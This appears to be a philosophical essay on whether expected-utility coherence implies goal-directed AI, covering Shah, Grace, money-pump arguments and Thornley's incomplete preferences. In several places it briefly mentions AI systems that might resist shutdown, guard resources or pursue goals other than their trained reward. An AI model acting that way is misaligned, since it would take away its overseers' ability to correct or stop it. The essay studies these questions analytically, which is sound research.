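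The same recipe gives us a utility function for any other policy. The robot might have to act in seven situations (one at the start, two after the first action and four after the second), so it has 2⁷ = 128 possible policies. The recipe also works for a robot with sensors in an unpredictable world. That robot earns its point for a prescribed action whatever it observes next, so following the policy is certain to give it the highest possible utility, and we don't need to know any probabilities.

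The utility function does not cause this behaviour. The robot might contain only a motor and a timer. We worked out the utilities from the policy, so we could not have used them to predict what the robot would do. A robot whose final goal was to twitch as often as possible would have a reason to guard its battery, and perhaps to stop people from switching it off, but the robot with the timer does nothing about its battery. If it breaks down, we can give the highest utility to the history in which it breaks down at that moment.

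One reason to allow outcomes like these is that people often care about how things happen as well as how they end. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has less money and is back where she started. Grace (2021) points out in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that nobody thinks her irrational, because she may have wanted to visit Paris and then come home. Utility over histories can also represent a concern for rules. Hibbard (2015) suggests in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* rating each history by how many rules the agent breaks in it and how serious they are.

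### Three claims about behaviour and preference

Shah's result is easy to confuse with a weaker claim and with a false one. The weaker claim, which is trivially true, is that any observed behaviour fits some utility function over histories. If we watch the robot produce TST, we can give TST a utility of 1 and the other seven histories 0, or give all eight the same utility and call the robot indifferent. We have seen the robot act in only three of its seven possible situations, so 16 of the 128 policies would have produced the same behaviour.

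Shah's result that any policy is optimal for some utility function over histories requires that utility can depend on the actions themselves and that the robot doesn't control how long it lasts. Suppose the robot gets one point for each action that follows the policy. If it always twitches, it acts three times and earns three points. If it could plug itself in at the first step instead, it would act five times, losing the first point but able to earn four afterwards. We can fix this by giving no more points after the first departure from the policy.

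A policy that involves chance needs a different adjustment. If the robot tosses a coin before each action, we have to give a point for twitching and a point for keeping still, so that all eight histories have a utility of 3. Every policy is then optimal, including the robot's.

Not all preferences over histories are coherent, because the axioms apply to histories just as they apply to other outcomes. A robot that prefers TTT to TST, TST to SSS and SSS to TTT has circular preferences, which no utility function can represent. A robot violates independence if it prefers TTT to TST but prefers an even chance of TST or SSS to an even chance of TTT or SSS.

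The false claim can look like Shah's because a robot with circular preferences still does something. Suppose it produces TTT. We can easily find a utility function on which TTT is best, but that function won't represent the robot's preferences, since the robot prefers SSS to TTT. Anyone who equates preference with choice will have trouble making this distinction, because on that view there may be nothing to the robot's preferences beyond its having produced TTT.

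### Actions that share no outcomes

Independence is especially hard to test when outcomes are histories. Hibbard takes an outcome to be the whole sequence of an agent's actions and observations. If the robot twitches now, every history that can result contains a twitch at this point, and if it keeps still, none of them does. Two different actions therefore cannot lead to the same outcome. Independence is a condition on preferences between pA + (1 − p)C and pB + (1 − p)C, which can both yield C, so the robot never has to choose between the prospects it applies to.

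Hibbard concludes that violating independence would not stop an agent of this kind from deciding what to do. Circular preferences might, because they can leave it without any action that it prefers to all the others. For a robot with fixed beliefs, we can go further and infer that its choices will never reveal a violation of independence, because Shah's construction supplies a utility function that fits any policy it follows.

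The inference fails if we can restart the robot with different beliefs. Suppose that a lamp turns red or green after the robot acts. When we make it certain that the lamp will be red, it strictly prefers to twitch, and it also does so when we make it certain of green. But when we make it think that red and green are equally likely whatever it does, it strictly prefers to keep still. The first two preferences require

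u(T, red) > u(S, red) and u(T, green) > u(S, green).

If we add these inequalities and divide by two, we find that twitching has the higher expected utility when the colours are equally likely. The third preference requires the opposite, so no utility function over these four histories represents all three. The robot therefore violates the axioms even though its two actions never share an outcome. Hibbard mentions that when agents violate independence, their decisions may change in unintuitive ways as the probabilities change.

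The robot's defenders could still describe the histories in more detail. If each history includes what we made the robot expect, then "red when it expected red" and "red when it expected either" are different outcomes, and the conflict disappears. Broome worried, in the case of Maurice, that this kind of redescription would make coherence requirements empty.

### Coherence and goal-directed behaviour

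Grace describes a goal-directed system as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Shah concludes that coherence alone does not tell us whether a system is goal-directed in this sense. The twitching robot and a machine that always picks the option labelled "A" are not, but both have policies that maximize some utility function. Shah thinks people probably will build goal-directed machines, but only because of what people want and how they train machines, which cannot be deduced from a representation theorem.

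He supports this by imagining a world without chance in which an AI system can predict everything. Independence and continuity would barely constrain its preferences there, and coherence would require little more than transitivity. Transitivity alone seems very unlikely to make a machine dangerous. Yet if a machine is dangerous in our world because of what it wants, we would expect it to be dangerous in that world too. The danger must therefore come mainly from how the machine ranks outcomes, which the axioms leave open.

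Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, made a similar argument in 2019. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) agree with both and note that even an "agent" that does nothing trivially counts as maximizing utility. They think we usually need further assumptions, such as limits on the possible utility functions, before we can draw strong conclusions about what advanced systems will do. They also criticize expected utility theory for not telling us which preferences are acceptable. Others would call this content neutrality and consider it a merit.

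One reply to Shah is that some utility functions are far more plausible than others as descriptions of a system. A computer program written to predict the twitching robot could just print "twitch" again and again. It could also model the whole world, work out the consequences of every possible movement and select the one with the highest utility, where utility is 1 for whatever the robot will actually do. The second program would be much longer and no more accurate. A chess program, however, is usually easier to predict by asking which move would help it win than by tracing its code. On this view, a system is goal-directed if treating it as an expected utility maximizer is the best way to predict it.

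Shah answers that the best way to predict something may depend on how much we know about it. People who know nothing about computers often predict their laptops best by treating them as if the laptops wanted things, but they needn't worry that their laptops will take over the world. Comparing the lengths of programs makes the test less dependent on the observer. But even if the test is a good one, Shah's main point stands, because the twitching robot satisfies the axioms but fails the test. Passing it must therefore take more than coherence.

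### Grace's reply, and two answers to it

Grace thinks Shah's argument shows less than people suppose, because it concerns only what coherence logically implies. Even if coherence is compatible with every kind of behaviour, it could still make some kinds much more probable, and we want to know whether it does.

This is true, but a small calculation shows how much depends on which utility functions we expect. If each of the robot's eight histories has a random utility, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each history has a 1/8 chance of being the best. A robot that tosses a fair coin before each action also has a 1/8 chance of producing each history. So if we know only that the robot maximizes one of these utility functions, we can predict its behaviour no better than if it were tossing coins. Coherence changes the probabilities only if some utility functions over histories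 are more likely than others. Grace expects this, because she thinks AI systems with anything like preferences will probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points or clicks.

Her other objection is that an agent can look coherent from outside without being coherent. She imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership that is no better than the first one. Perhaps the assistant wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But suppose it wants its user to have money and a good membership, and weighs these differently in different comparisons. Then it has a reason to change by its own standards, and if it notices the problem and can alter its preferences, its behaviour will change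 too.

Grace describes two parked cars with a couple in each to show that there can be a fact about what is going on inside an agent. One couple are enjoying sitting there. The other are stuck because one of them wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars are stationary, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settle their argument.

Grace expects such changes to leave an agent wanting roughly what it wanted before but wasting less, so it will usually be more effective at getting what it wants. Few agents would reform themselves into twitching robots. Suppose an agent starts out indifferent about trading any number of blue balls from ten to fifteen for a red one. We should expect it to end up valuing a red ball at some definite number of blue ones, such as twelve, rather than developing a passion for one particular sequence of trades or for riding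 dolphins.

She doesn't claim that this pressure is strong. People still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary page she wrote for AI Impacts, lists the conditions for an agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to make the problem worth its attention, be able to change its preferences, and respond to the loss by becoming coherent. An agent could instead reason that each exchange was good and conclude that losing money is good.

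Shah replies that he and Grace are talking about different steps. He was arguing against the idea that a system must have goals because it is intelligent. Grace starts with a system that already has weak, conflicting goals and argues that it will tend to pursue them more consistently. Shah finds this reasonable, though he does not know how large the effect is. Grace accepts the distinction, and little disagreement remains. Whether a given machine has even weak goals is still an open question.

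More fundamentally, Ngo doubts that anyone knows what it means for a real agent to maximize expected utility. He compares utility to the health points of a game character, who dies when they run out. Health points are clearly related to real health, and one could prove theorems about them, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would not get far. Grace suggests that the internal features that count as preferences tend to produce actions favouring some outcomes over others. But this again defines preferences by behaviour, and Shah's construction makes such a definition too easy to satisfy.

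An approximate concept can still be useful. If doctors could prove that the best way to ration treatment was to give every patient a number of health points, they would be wise to learn how to estimate those points, even if the number didn't describe how the liver or any other organ worked. We don't need a complete theory of preference to see that the couples in the two cars differ. But Ngo is right that we can't learn from the theorems what to look for inside a machine.

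None of this counts against content neutrality. Grace herself mentions an agent that will trade fifteen blue balls for a red one on Tuesdays and ten on other days. Its preferences are consistent, so it faces no obvious internal pressure to change. The pressure she describes is pressure to resolve conflicts between an agent's preferences, however odd they are.

### Utility over states of the world

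Shah's construction depends on letting utility vary with the robot's actions. We could instead require utility to depend only on the state of the world at a given moment. This restriction often makes coherence more informative. Suppose a robot twice chooses whether to press a left or a right button. If it presses left first, it stays in the hall whatever it presses next. If it presses right first, it enters a corridor, and its second press then takes it to the kitchen (left) or the workshop (right). The four possible histories lead to only three final states.

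If the four histories have independent random utilities, the best one begins with "right" half the time. If the three final states have independent random utilities instead, each has a 1/3 chance of being the best, and two of them require the robot to press right first, so a coherent robot leaves the hall with probability 2/3. It tends to keep its options open, which is one of the habits that worry some people about goal-directed machines.

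The restriction does not exclude the twitching robot. If twitching leaves the rest of the world unchanged, and we do not count the twitches as part of the final state, all of the robot's policies lead to the same state and are equally good. The restriction also rules nothing out if the final state includes a complete record of the robot's actions. Every history then ends in a different state, so a utility function over final states can represent any preferences that a utility function over histories can.

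Rationality does not require anyone to care only about states. Maurice cares about what he turned down, and someone who keeps her promises cares about what she said last week. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, one limitation of many reward functions in AI is that they cannot express preferences about how things unfold over time. If the axioms required people to care only about states, they would no longer be neutral, because they would forbid people to care about the past except through its present traces. It is better to treat this restriction as an empirical assumption about particular agents.

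The assumption may be well supported for AI systems. In 2026 a defender of coherence arguments objected to Shah that training which rewards later results will penalize a system for going round in circles. Such training is therefore unlikely to produce systems that want to go round in circles for its own sake. This is a strong reason to expect trained systems to care about results, but it comes from how people train them. Shah argued that the case for goal-directed machines needs a premise of this sort.

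Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, makes a similar appeal to selection. He says an agent with intransitive preferences will pay to trade round a cycle and end up poorer, so competition may favour agents that look like maximizers. But he also gives complete trajectories, which are a kind of history, as an example of outcomes the theorem covers. In that case, an agent that pays for a round trip may have wanted the trip and be coherent. It will still run out of money, and competition would then eliminate it for being poor, just as quickly whether or not it was coherent. Levine adds that systems trained to maximize a reward often do not adopt that reward as their goal, so even a full description of the training would not settle what they want.

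### Simplicity

We could also assume that an agent's utility function is fairly simple. A robot with two actions and N steps might face 2ᴺ − 1 situations, which is seven for three steps and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred, too many for any machine to store a separate, arbitrary instruction for each. Real machines must therefore follow policies with shorter descriptions, which rules out most of the policies to which Shah's construction applies.

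The policy of always twitching has one of the shortest descriptions of any policy. The utility function that the construction gives it is also short, since it only counts twitches. A simple utility function therefore does not guarantee interesting behaviour. The test that compared prediction programs does better here because it measures whether mentioning utility makes the robot's behaviour easier to predict, and mentioning utility does not help with the twitching robot.

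Simplicity is not a requirement of rationality either. Most people want many things, under conditions they could not list, and nobody would call them incoherent for that reason. When we prefer simple utility functions, we are assuming something about which agents exist, or following a rule for choosing between explanations of what we see.

### Behaviour in other circumstances

Knowing what a system would do in other circumstances can help us find a conflict in its choices, but whether it does depends on which circumstances we vary. A policy already specifies what the robot would do in every situation it could reach by acting differently, and Shah's construction fits all of those choices. To find a conflict, we have to compare choices between the same outcomes under different conditions, as we did when we changed what the robot expected of the lamp.

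This restriction has a better claim than the others to be a requirement of rationality. The axioms apply to all of an agent's preferences between prospects, including prospects it will never face, so an agent whose choices would conflict in different conditions may be incoherent even if the conflict never arises. What the agent would choose and whether it regards the outcomes as the same are still empirical matters. The requirement is also neutral, because it would apply in the same way to a robot that hated twitching.

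Levine uses a thermostat to show what such tests can reveal. If someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will turn the air conditioner up whenever the room gets colder, making the room colder still. It keeps a room warm only while everything around it works in the usual way. To keep succeeding after changes like this, an agent would need to keep track of how its surroundings worked.

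Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt have proved a theorem to this effect, which Levine explains. If an agent's choices remain close to optimal under a wide enough range of interventions, we can work out an approximate model of its environment from those choices. The theorem applies to almost all decision problems in which the agent's decision does not alter the conditions that determine how well it does. It also assumes that we already know the agent's utility function. Levine warns that without further assumptions, we cannot identify both the goal and the model from behaviour alone, because many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. We met a version of this problem when we could not tell from an agent's bets whether it valued money in dollars or in yen.

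### Measuring goal-directedness

Some researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness instead of inferring it from coherence. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, describe earlier work by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, who in 2018 calculated the probability that a system was better described as an "agent" than as a "device", but tested the method only in small simulated grids. Xu and Rivera wanted something easier to compute. They compare two ways of generating a policy. One is to pick a policy at random. The other is to pick a reward function at random and then take a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The goal-directedness of a policy π is the ratio

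G(π) = P(π given a random reward function) / P(π given a random choice of policy).

A high ratio means that π is much likelier to come from pursuing some reward than from picking a policy blindly.

We can apply the same idea to the robot with two buttons, where random pressing produces each of the four sequences with probability 1/4. If the reward is random and depends only on the final state, an optimal agent chooses the sequence that leads to the kitchen with probability 1/3, so that sequence scores 4/3. The agent presses left twice with probability 1/6, because the hall is best a third of the time and the second press then makes no difference, so that sequence scores 2/3. But if every history has its own independent random reward, all four sequences score 1. Whoever uses the measure must therefore decide which rewards are plausible, and the axioms do not help with that.

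Xu and Rivera tested their measure on thousands of randomly generated environments with ten states and four actions. They computed optimal policies for half of the environments, chose random policies for the other half, and trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds. The most useful feature was whether a policy ever stayed in the same state. Policies that the classifier rated as more goal-directed stayed in place less often and tended to reach more states, much as our robot tends to leave the hall.

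They also tried the idea on Meta's language model Llama 2. They trained some copies on mathematics problems with feedback on every token (a word or part of a word), and others with feedback on only one token per text. They treated these as rough equivalents of frequent and rare rewards, the second of which require an agent to plan further ahead. A classifier learned to distinguish the two kinds of model from their internal activity. It also put models trained on a different set of problems in the right order, including some that had received feedback on ten tokens per text.

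Xu and Rivera call this evidence preliminary. It shows that the frequency of feedback during training leaves a detectable trace, and that the trace appears in more than one set of problems. It is much weaker evidence about goals. A model that received feedback on one word in each text was still learning to predict that word, and the experiment did not test whether it would plan ahead to bring about any outcome.

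## The trader who pays to go round in a circle

The usual reason given for obeying the axioms is that an agent who doesn't can end up paying for something it could have kept for free. Philosophers call this a money-pump argument. It depends on the agent losing something, and an agent can only lose something it wants. So even if the axioms are neutral about ends, the main argument for them might work only on agents with particular ends.

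### The dean's three contracts

Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first example in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. In Gustafsson's retelling, a dean has three contracts on his desk:

- A, a full professorship at $5,000,
- B, an associate professorship at $5,500,
- C, an assistant professorship at $6,000.

The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case he gets a higher rank for only slightly less money. But he prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. He holds A and has $10, and the dean charges a dollar for every exchange. The candidate pays a dollar to exchange A for C, another to exchange C for B, and a third to exchange B for A. He now has $7 and the contract he started with. He preferred the result of each exchange, even after the fee, so the dean can offer him the same three exchanges again.

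Gustafsson is not sure that the 1955 paper was about exploitation. Its point may have been only that the candidate would regret choosing any of the three contracts, because he would always have preferred another. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, quotes a passage from the paper that says a rational choice selects an alternative to which none is preferred. Circular preferences make such a choice impossible. This argument does not depend on the dean or the fees, but Thoma has a good answer to it. If, for every option, the candidate prefers another, "choose the best" is useless advice for him and he needs a different rule. This does not show that his preferences are irrational. To show that they are, the money pump has to add a loss that he should mind.

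### A version for people who see it coming

A candidate who knows all three offers in advance can avoid being exploited. He can see that he would accept the last exchange, so accepting the second would leave him with A and $7. He would rather have C and $9, so he pays a dollar for C and refuses the second offer.

In Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), the exploiter overcomes such foresight by being persistent and repeating any offer that the agent refuses. But that version assumes the agent would trust himself to choose rationally even after making an irrational choice, and someone who has just blundered may have reason to doubt himself. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, remove this weakness. Let A⁻ be contract A minus a dollar. The candidate holds A, and the dean tells him about three offers, which will end as soon as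 he accepts one:

| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A⁻ | Offer 2 follows |
| 2 | B | Offer 3 follows |
| 3 | C | He keeps A |

We can work backwards from the last offer:

- At offer 3 he would accept, because he prefers C to A.
- At offer 2 he knows that refusing would get him C. He prefers B, so he would accept.
- At offer 1 he knows that refusing would get him B. He prefers A⁻, so he accepts.

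The trader pays a dollar for contract A, which he could have kept by refusing all three offers. Someone who preferred A to both of the other contracts would have done so.

This reasoning doesn't require him to trust himself after a mistake. Suppose it were rational to refuse offer 1. He would then reach offer 2 still trusting himself. If it were also rational to refuse offer 2, he would expect to take C at offer 3. But he prefers B to C, so refusing offer 2 would be irrational, and he would take B. Since he prefers A⁻ to B, refusing offer 1 would be irrational too, which contradicts what we supposed.

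The loss can be much larger than a dollar. If a one-cent difference in price never changes the candidate's preferences, the dean can prepare about a hundred million offers, each costing a cent less than the one before. The first offer lets the candidate keep A for $1,000,000.02, and he accepts it.

One might object that the candidate can't count on his later self to keep A, so he makes no mistake at offer 1. Gustafsson agrees that the choice is reasonable given the candidate's preferences, but he faults the preferences themselves, because they are why the candidate can't count on himself.

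### The other axioms

A similar scheme works against someone who violates independence. Suppose he prefers tea to coffee but would rather toss a coin for coffee or water than for tea or water. He holds a ticket that gives him coffee on heads and water on tails. A seller offers to propose no trades if he pays a cent. If he refuses and the coin lands heads, the seller will offer him tea instead of coffee. He knows that he would accept, so refusing amounts to tossing for tea or water. He pays the cent. However the coin lands, he has a cent less than he would have had if he had refused both offers.

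Transitivity is harder to establish, because it also excludes patterns that contain indifference. Suppose someone prefers A to B, but is indifferent between B and C and between C and A. If a small fee always breaks a tie, these preferences produce a cycle. A minus a cent is better than B, B is better than C minus half a cent, and C minus half a cent is better than A minus a cent. Gustafsson concedes that the assumption about ties already contains part of what he wants to prove, and he gives another derivation that uses gambles.

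For continuity, Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump. An agent that puts paperclips before everything else will pay a fixed price for an arbitrarily small chance of one more paperclip. An exploiter can therefore collect the price and almost never have to deliver, but the agent always gets a chance of something it wants. Gustafsson mentions a very cautious way of ranking prospects that violates only continuity and never leads to a sure loss. He also allows that infinitely strong preferences, if rationality permits them, could justify paying such prices. The case for continuity therefore depends on a view about how much more an agent may want one thing than another.

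### Whether the trader has to want money

The dean's fees don't have to be in dollars. Gustafsson's argument only requires a "souring" of an outcome, which is the same outcome made worse in some respect the agent cares about. He says there is nothing irrational about giving money away if you don't prefer having more of it. Thoma suggests charging in time, embarrassment or secret recipes, and we could charge a paperclip maximizer in paperclips.

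The argument assumes that the agent would accept some fee to get what it prefers. Gustafsson requires that if you prefer A to B, you also prefer some soured (that is, worse) version of A to B. This seems false of agents that care only about things that come in whole units, like paperclips, so he lets the exploiter impose a small chance of losing a unit instead.

But consider a miser who cares first about money and considers the flavour of his ice cream only when prices are equal. His preferences among three flavours are circular. He would trade round the circle for free, but he would never pay or risk a cent to get from one flavour to the next. If he cares about nothing else, nobody can exploit him. He still counts as irrational under the requirement of a margin, because of how he weighs money against flavour. Someone who put flavour first and had circular preferences about money would count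 as irrational for the same reason, so the requirement does not favour any particular end.

### Worse by whose standard

Thoma asks what is wrong with ending up with A⁻. Many decision theorists assume what she calls preference-based instrumental rationality, on which an agent's preferences between complete outcomes are the only standard for judging its choices. The candidate prefers A to A⁻, but whatever he ends up with, he prefers something else. He prefers A⁻ to one other outcome, B, and prefers two others, A and C, to A⁻. Likewise, he prefers B to one other outcome, C, and prefers two others, A and A⁻, to B. Thoma concludes that no rule based only on preferences between outcomes could allow the equivalent of B while forbidding A⁻. Yet we think paying for A is foolish and ending up with B is not.

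I think this conclusion is too strong, because a rule that Gustafsson discusses does this. It forbids an option X if you prefer some other available option both to X and to everything you prefer X to. The candidate prefers A to both A⁻ and B, and B is the only option he prefers A⁻ to, so the rule forbids A⁻. It allows B, because he prefers B to C but doesn't prefer A or A⁻ to C. It allows A and C for similar reasons. His own ranking therefore gives him a reason to avoid A⁻ that doesn't apply to the other three, without any assumption about the value of money. However, the rule can't protect him from the dean, because it requires him to choose A⁻ over B once A is no longer available for free.

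Thoma's own explanation starts from desires for features of outcomes, such as a high salary or a short commute. Following the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, she thinks it is irrational to end up with something that is the same as another available option except that it is worse in one respect you care about. The candidate gives up a dollar, which he wants, and gets nothing he wants in return.

But this doesn't yet require him to give up his circular preferences. He could keep them for most purposes and, at the crucial moment, decline to act on one of them or temporarily change it. His dispositions to choose would then vary with time and context, which is bad for him only if he wants them to be stable. Thoma concludes that the core requirements of decision theory apply only to agents who have this desire.

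If she is right, defenders of the axioms can say that everyone must have acyclic preferences only if they also say that everyone ought to want stability, which is a claim about what to want. Otherwise, they must accept that people who don't want stability have no reason to be coherent.

### Traders who enjoy the trading

Suppose the candidate loves haggling and thinks three dollars a fair price for an afternoon of it. Gustafsson's final outcomes include everything the agent cares about, so they include the haggling the candidate bought with his three dollars, and "A and $7 after an afternoon's haggling" is not simply a worse version of "A and $10". To exploit him, the dean would need to find circular preferences among outcomes that include the haggling and be able to offer those outcomes in a suitable order. Gustafsson acknowledges that the possibility of such a situation is a substantial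 assumption.

Other traders could use the same defence. Someone with circular preferences might refuse the dean's first offer and say he prefers B to "A⁻ when I could have kept A". Gustafsson blocks this with a rule close to Broome's principle of individuation, and argues that it is irrational to care for its own sake about whether someone has exploited you. In the standard pump, the candidate has already lost the chance to keep A for free by the time he can exchange B for A⁻, so that chance is a sunk cost. In the later version, Gustafsson thinks the candidate should treat A as lost even at the first offer, because the candidate knows he won't keep it.

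Yet Gustafsson does let people care about some facts of this kind. He allows Maurice to care about cowardice. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin than simply give the treat to either child, but if Abigail wins the toss, the mother prefers that Abigail get it. Gustafsson accepts that Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from her getting it unfairly.

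He calls his restriction on what people may prefer "a departure from a purely formal approach to decision theory". I think he is right, and the departure matters here. Many people would rather lose a contract than let a dean make a fool of them, and it is hard to see why preferences based on courage or fairness should count as rational when those based on pride do not. A neutral version of the argument would count whatever differences the agent cares about, as Dreier proposed for Maurice. It would then apply only to traders who don't mind how they come to hold a contract. This group is smaller than the group of all traders with circular preferences, but it probably includes most people who care mainly about the job.

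### Keeping to a plan

The dean also relies on the candidate's preferences staying the same. Gustafsson stipulates that they do. He replies to anyone who would change them that if you must abandon preferences to avoid exploitation, those are the preferences the argument was meant to discredit. The candidate could answer, in the spirit of Thoma's objection, that he would change them only temporarily.

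The candidate might instead keep his preferences, plan to refuse all three offers and stick to the plan, which the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute choice. This works against the dean, but at offer 3 the candidate must keep A although he prefers C. Gustafsson objects that this is irrational, because the descriptions of A and C already include everything the candidate cares about. Saying that the plan makes him unable to accept C doesn't answer the objection, because the ability to bind himself would be an extra option at the start, and the dean could charge him for it. The candidate might come to care about keeping to plans for its own sake, but Gustafsson calls this irrational too, for the same reason that he rejects caring about exploitation.

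Constructivists, who treat preferences as a summary of choices, will find resolute choice hard to describe. If the candidate keeps A when he could have C, they have to say that he doesn't prefer C to A in that situation. Realists think a person can act against a preference, so for them the dispute is about whether doing so can be rational.

Much depends on what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, the principle that how rational an option is depends only on what can still happen, not on options that are no longer available. *Money Pump with Foresight* supports a similar view, since it treats the rationality of actions as a local matter and denies that rationality requires resoluteness. But a defender of circular preferences only needs rationality to permit resoluteness. *Money Pump with Foresight* also questions whether exploitability proves that an agent is irrational.

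Gustafsson answers a related objection from a later article by Thoma. When we work backwards through the offers, we judge each choice by the prospects still open, but when we criticize the candidate for paying, we judge him by the prospects he had at the start. Thoma argues that these two standards conflict for some agents who violate independence. Gustafsson replies that they never conflict for agents who maximize expected utility, so a conflict shows that the agent is irrational. This reply establishes that we can consistently hold both standards, but it gives someone who accepts only one no reason to adopt the other. A resolute agent can say that he judges his choices by the prospects he had when he made his plan.

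### Gaps in an agent's preferences

The ability to remember what one has turned down is most useful to agents with incomplete preferences. Suppose you can't compare an apple with an orange. This is different from being indifferent between them, because taking a cent off the apple doesn't make you prefer the orange. You might exchange the apple for the orange and then the orange for the apple minus a cent, and neither choice would go against your preferences. But nothing forces you to make both exchanges, so Gustafsson constructs a scheme that does more. You hold an apple, and a dealer will make up to four offers, stopping when you accept one:

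| Offer | What you get if you accept |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | The apple, minus one cent |
| 2 | The apple, minus two cents |
| 3 | An orange |
| 4 | An orange, minus one cent |

At offer 4 you might accept or refuse, since you have no preference between the apple and the cheaper orange. Refusing offer 3 might therefore leave you with an orange minus a cent and cannot get you anything you prefer to an orange, so accepting is safer. At offer 2 you have no preference between accepting and waiting for the orange. Refusing offer 1 might lead to the apple minus two cents and cannot lead to anything you prefer to the apple minus one, so you accept and pay a cent for your own apple.

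In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a policy that avoids this loss, which is never to choose an option if you prefer something you have already turned down. If you have refused the apple minus one cent, you won't accept the apple minus two cents, and if you have refused the orange, you won't accept the orange minus one cent. You can safely refuse the first offer, because you will end up with an apple or an orange and all your money. The policy also never requires you to act against a preference, so it is much easier to defend than the candidate's plan to keep A when he prefers C.

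Gustafsson objects to such policies because, once the orange is gone, it is hard to see why having refused it should matter. He also argues that refusing the first offer is irrational even if you are certain how you will choose later, because whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what you will in fact do afterwards. I find this unconvincing. Someone who reliably follows Thornley's policy loses nothing by her own standards, and she can know this before she starts. The money pump does not show that her preferences must be complete.

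Writers on advanced AI had often cited theorems to show that an agent that does not maximize expected utility risks choosing options it considers worse than others it could have had. Thornley's more general claim was that no theorem shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, does not show that agents who violate its axioms will lose anything by doing so. Showing that requires a separate argument about exploitation, with further premises that one can reject.

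Some critics replied that Thornley was quibbling about words, since the theorems are plainly relevant to coherence and hardly anyone had drawn so strong a conclusion from them. He answered that one can define "coherence theorem" more loosely, but that the resulting argument either has a false premise or doesn't support its conclusion. Other critics appealed to the complete class theorem, a result in statistics about policies that no alternative dominates. Thornley replied that this theorem assumes complete preferences.

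A more interesting reply was that an agent which follows Thornley's policy will appear to have complete preferences. After it has chosen the orange over the apple, an observer could say that it valued them equally. But a single record of choices fits many sets of preferences, as we saw with the twitching robot. An agent that valued the two fruits equally would also accept a cent to switch, while this one might not. Thornley cares about the difference because he hopes to use incomplete preferences to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down.

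Even a perfect money-pump argument would not be enough to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. Gustafsson claims only that certain preferences would lead to exploitation in some possible situation, however unlikely, and he denies that an agent's rationality can depend on its luck in avoiding exploitation. A prediction, however, depends on how often the situation arises. The philosopher Adam Bales argues against the inference that advanced AI will avoid exploitation and will therefore act as if it maximized expected utility. Thornley's policy illustrates one way this inference can fail, since a system could avoid the loss by remembering what it had refused.

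### A better act that Savage's axioms rank as equal

People who defend the axioms by arguing that violators can be exploited usually assume that an agent who satisfies the axioms will prefer an option that is certain to pay more. In 2026 two researchers announced a proof that Savage's axioms do not guarantee this.

Suppose a machine picks a positive whole number n. It is certain to pick one, but each number has a probability of zero. One act always pays $100. Another pays $100 plus 1/n dollars, which is always more. But the extra payment is less than a cent unless n is 100 or lower, and those hundred numbers together have a probability of zero. The same reasoning works for any smaller sum. If utility changes smoothly around $100, the two acts therefore have exactly the same expected utility, and Savage's agent is indifferent between them.

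The example works because Savage counts every set of states as an event and doesn't require the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities to add up to the probability that one of them occurs. If we add that requirement, numbers that each have probability zero can't together have probability one, and the example fails. It also fails if every act has only finitely many possible payments. Where there are more states than whole numbers, the general proof uses an additional axiom of set theory. Similar examples were already known, but the new claim is that every probability function that satisfies all of Savage's axioms has this defect.

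Nobody can use the defect as a money pump. An exploiter would have to offer more than $100, such as $100.01 for certain, to make the agent strictly prefer to give up the better act. But that pays more than the better act whenever n is above 100, so the agent is no longer sure to lose. The proof is a good reason not to claim that Savage's axioms always protect an agent from choosing a dominated option. It has little bearing on what an agent may want, because it applies to anything that can vary by arbitrarily small amounts.

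### Which assumptions are about ends

We can sort the assumptions with the relabelling test from the paperclip agent. An assumption passes if it still holds after we exchange the outcomes in it. The rule that forbids A⁻ passes because it refers only to which options the agent prefers to which. Both this rule and the choice of fee restate the candidate's own ranking. The requirement that preferences persist despite a small fee also passes, but it is a substantive demand on how strong preferences have to be, and the miser has little reason to accept it.

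Decision-tree separability does not refer to any particular outcomes either, but it is still a substantive claim about how to choose. A trader's ranking of contracts does not commit him to it, and a resolute trader can reject it whatever his preferences are.

The requirement not to care about exploitation, or about keeping to a plan, fails the test. If we swap "I let the dean exploit me" and "I was a coward", it becomes a requirement not to care about cowardice, and Gustafsson rejects that requirement. He needs the original requirement to show that circular preferences are irrational for everyone. Without it, the argument still works against a candidate who wants only rank and salary, doesn't care how he gets them, and judges each offer by what he can still have.

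## The hedonist who is indifferent to future Tuesdays

The dean's candidate had circular preferences at a single time. People can also prefer one thing on Monday and the opposite on Tuesday, even though their preferences on each day are coherent. None of the four axioms mentions time, so if rationality requires people to agree with their later selves, this is a further requirement.

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives the famous example of a hedonist who cares greatly about the quality of his future experiences, and cares equally about every part of his future except future Tuesdays. While it is Tuesday, he minds pain as much as anyone does. But he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday, so he would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. His indifference is a bare fact about him and doesn't come from confusion. He knows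 that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he is the one it will hurt, and that "Tuesday" is only a name in a conventional calendar.

### Monday's preferences and Tuesday's

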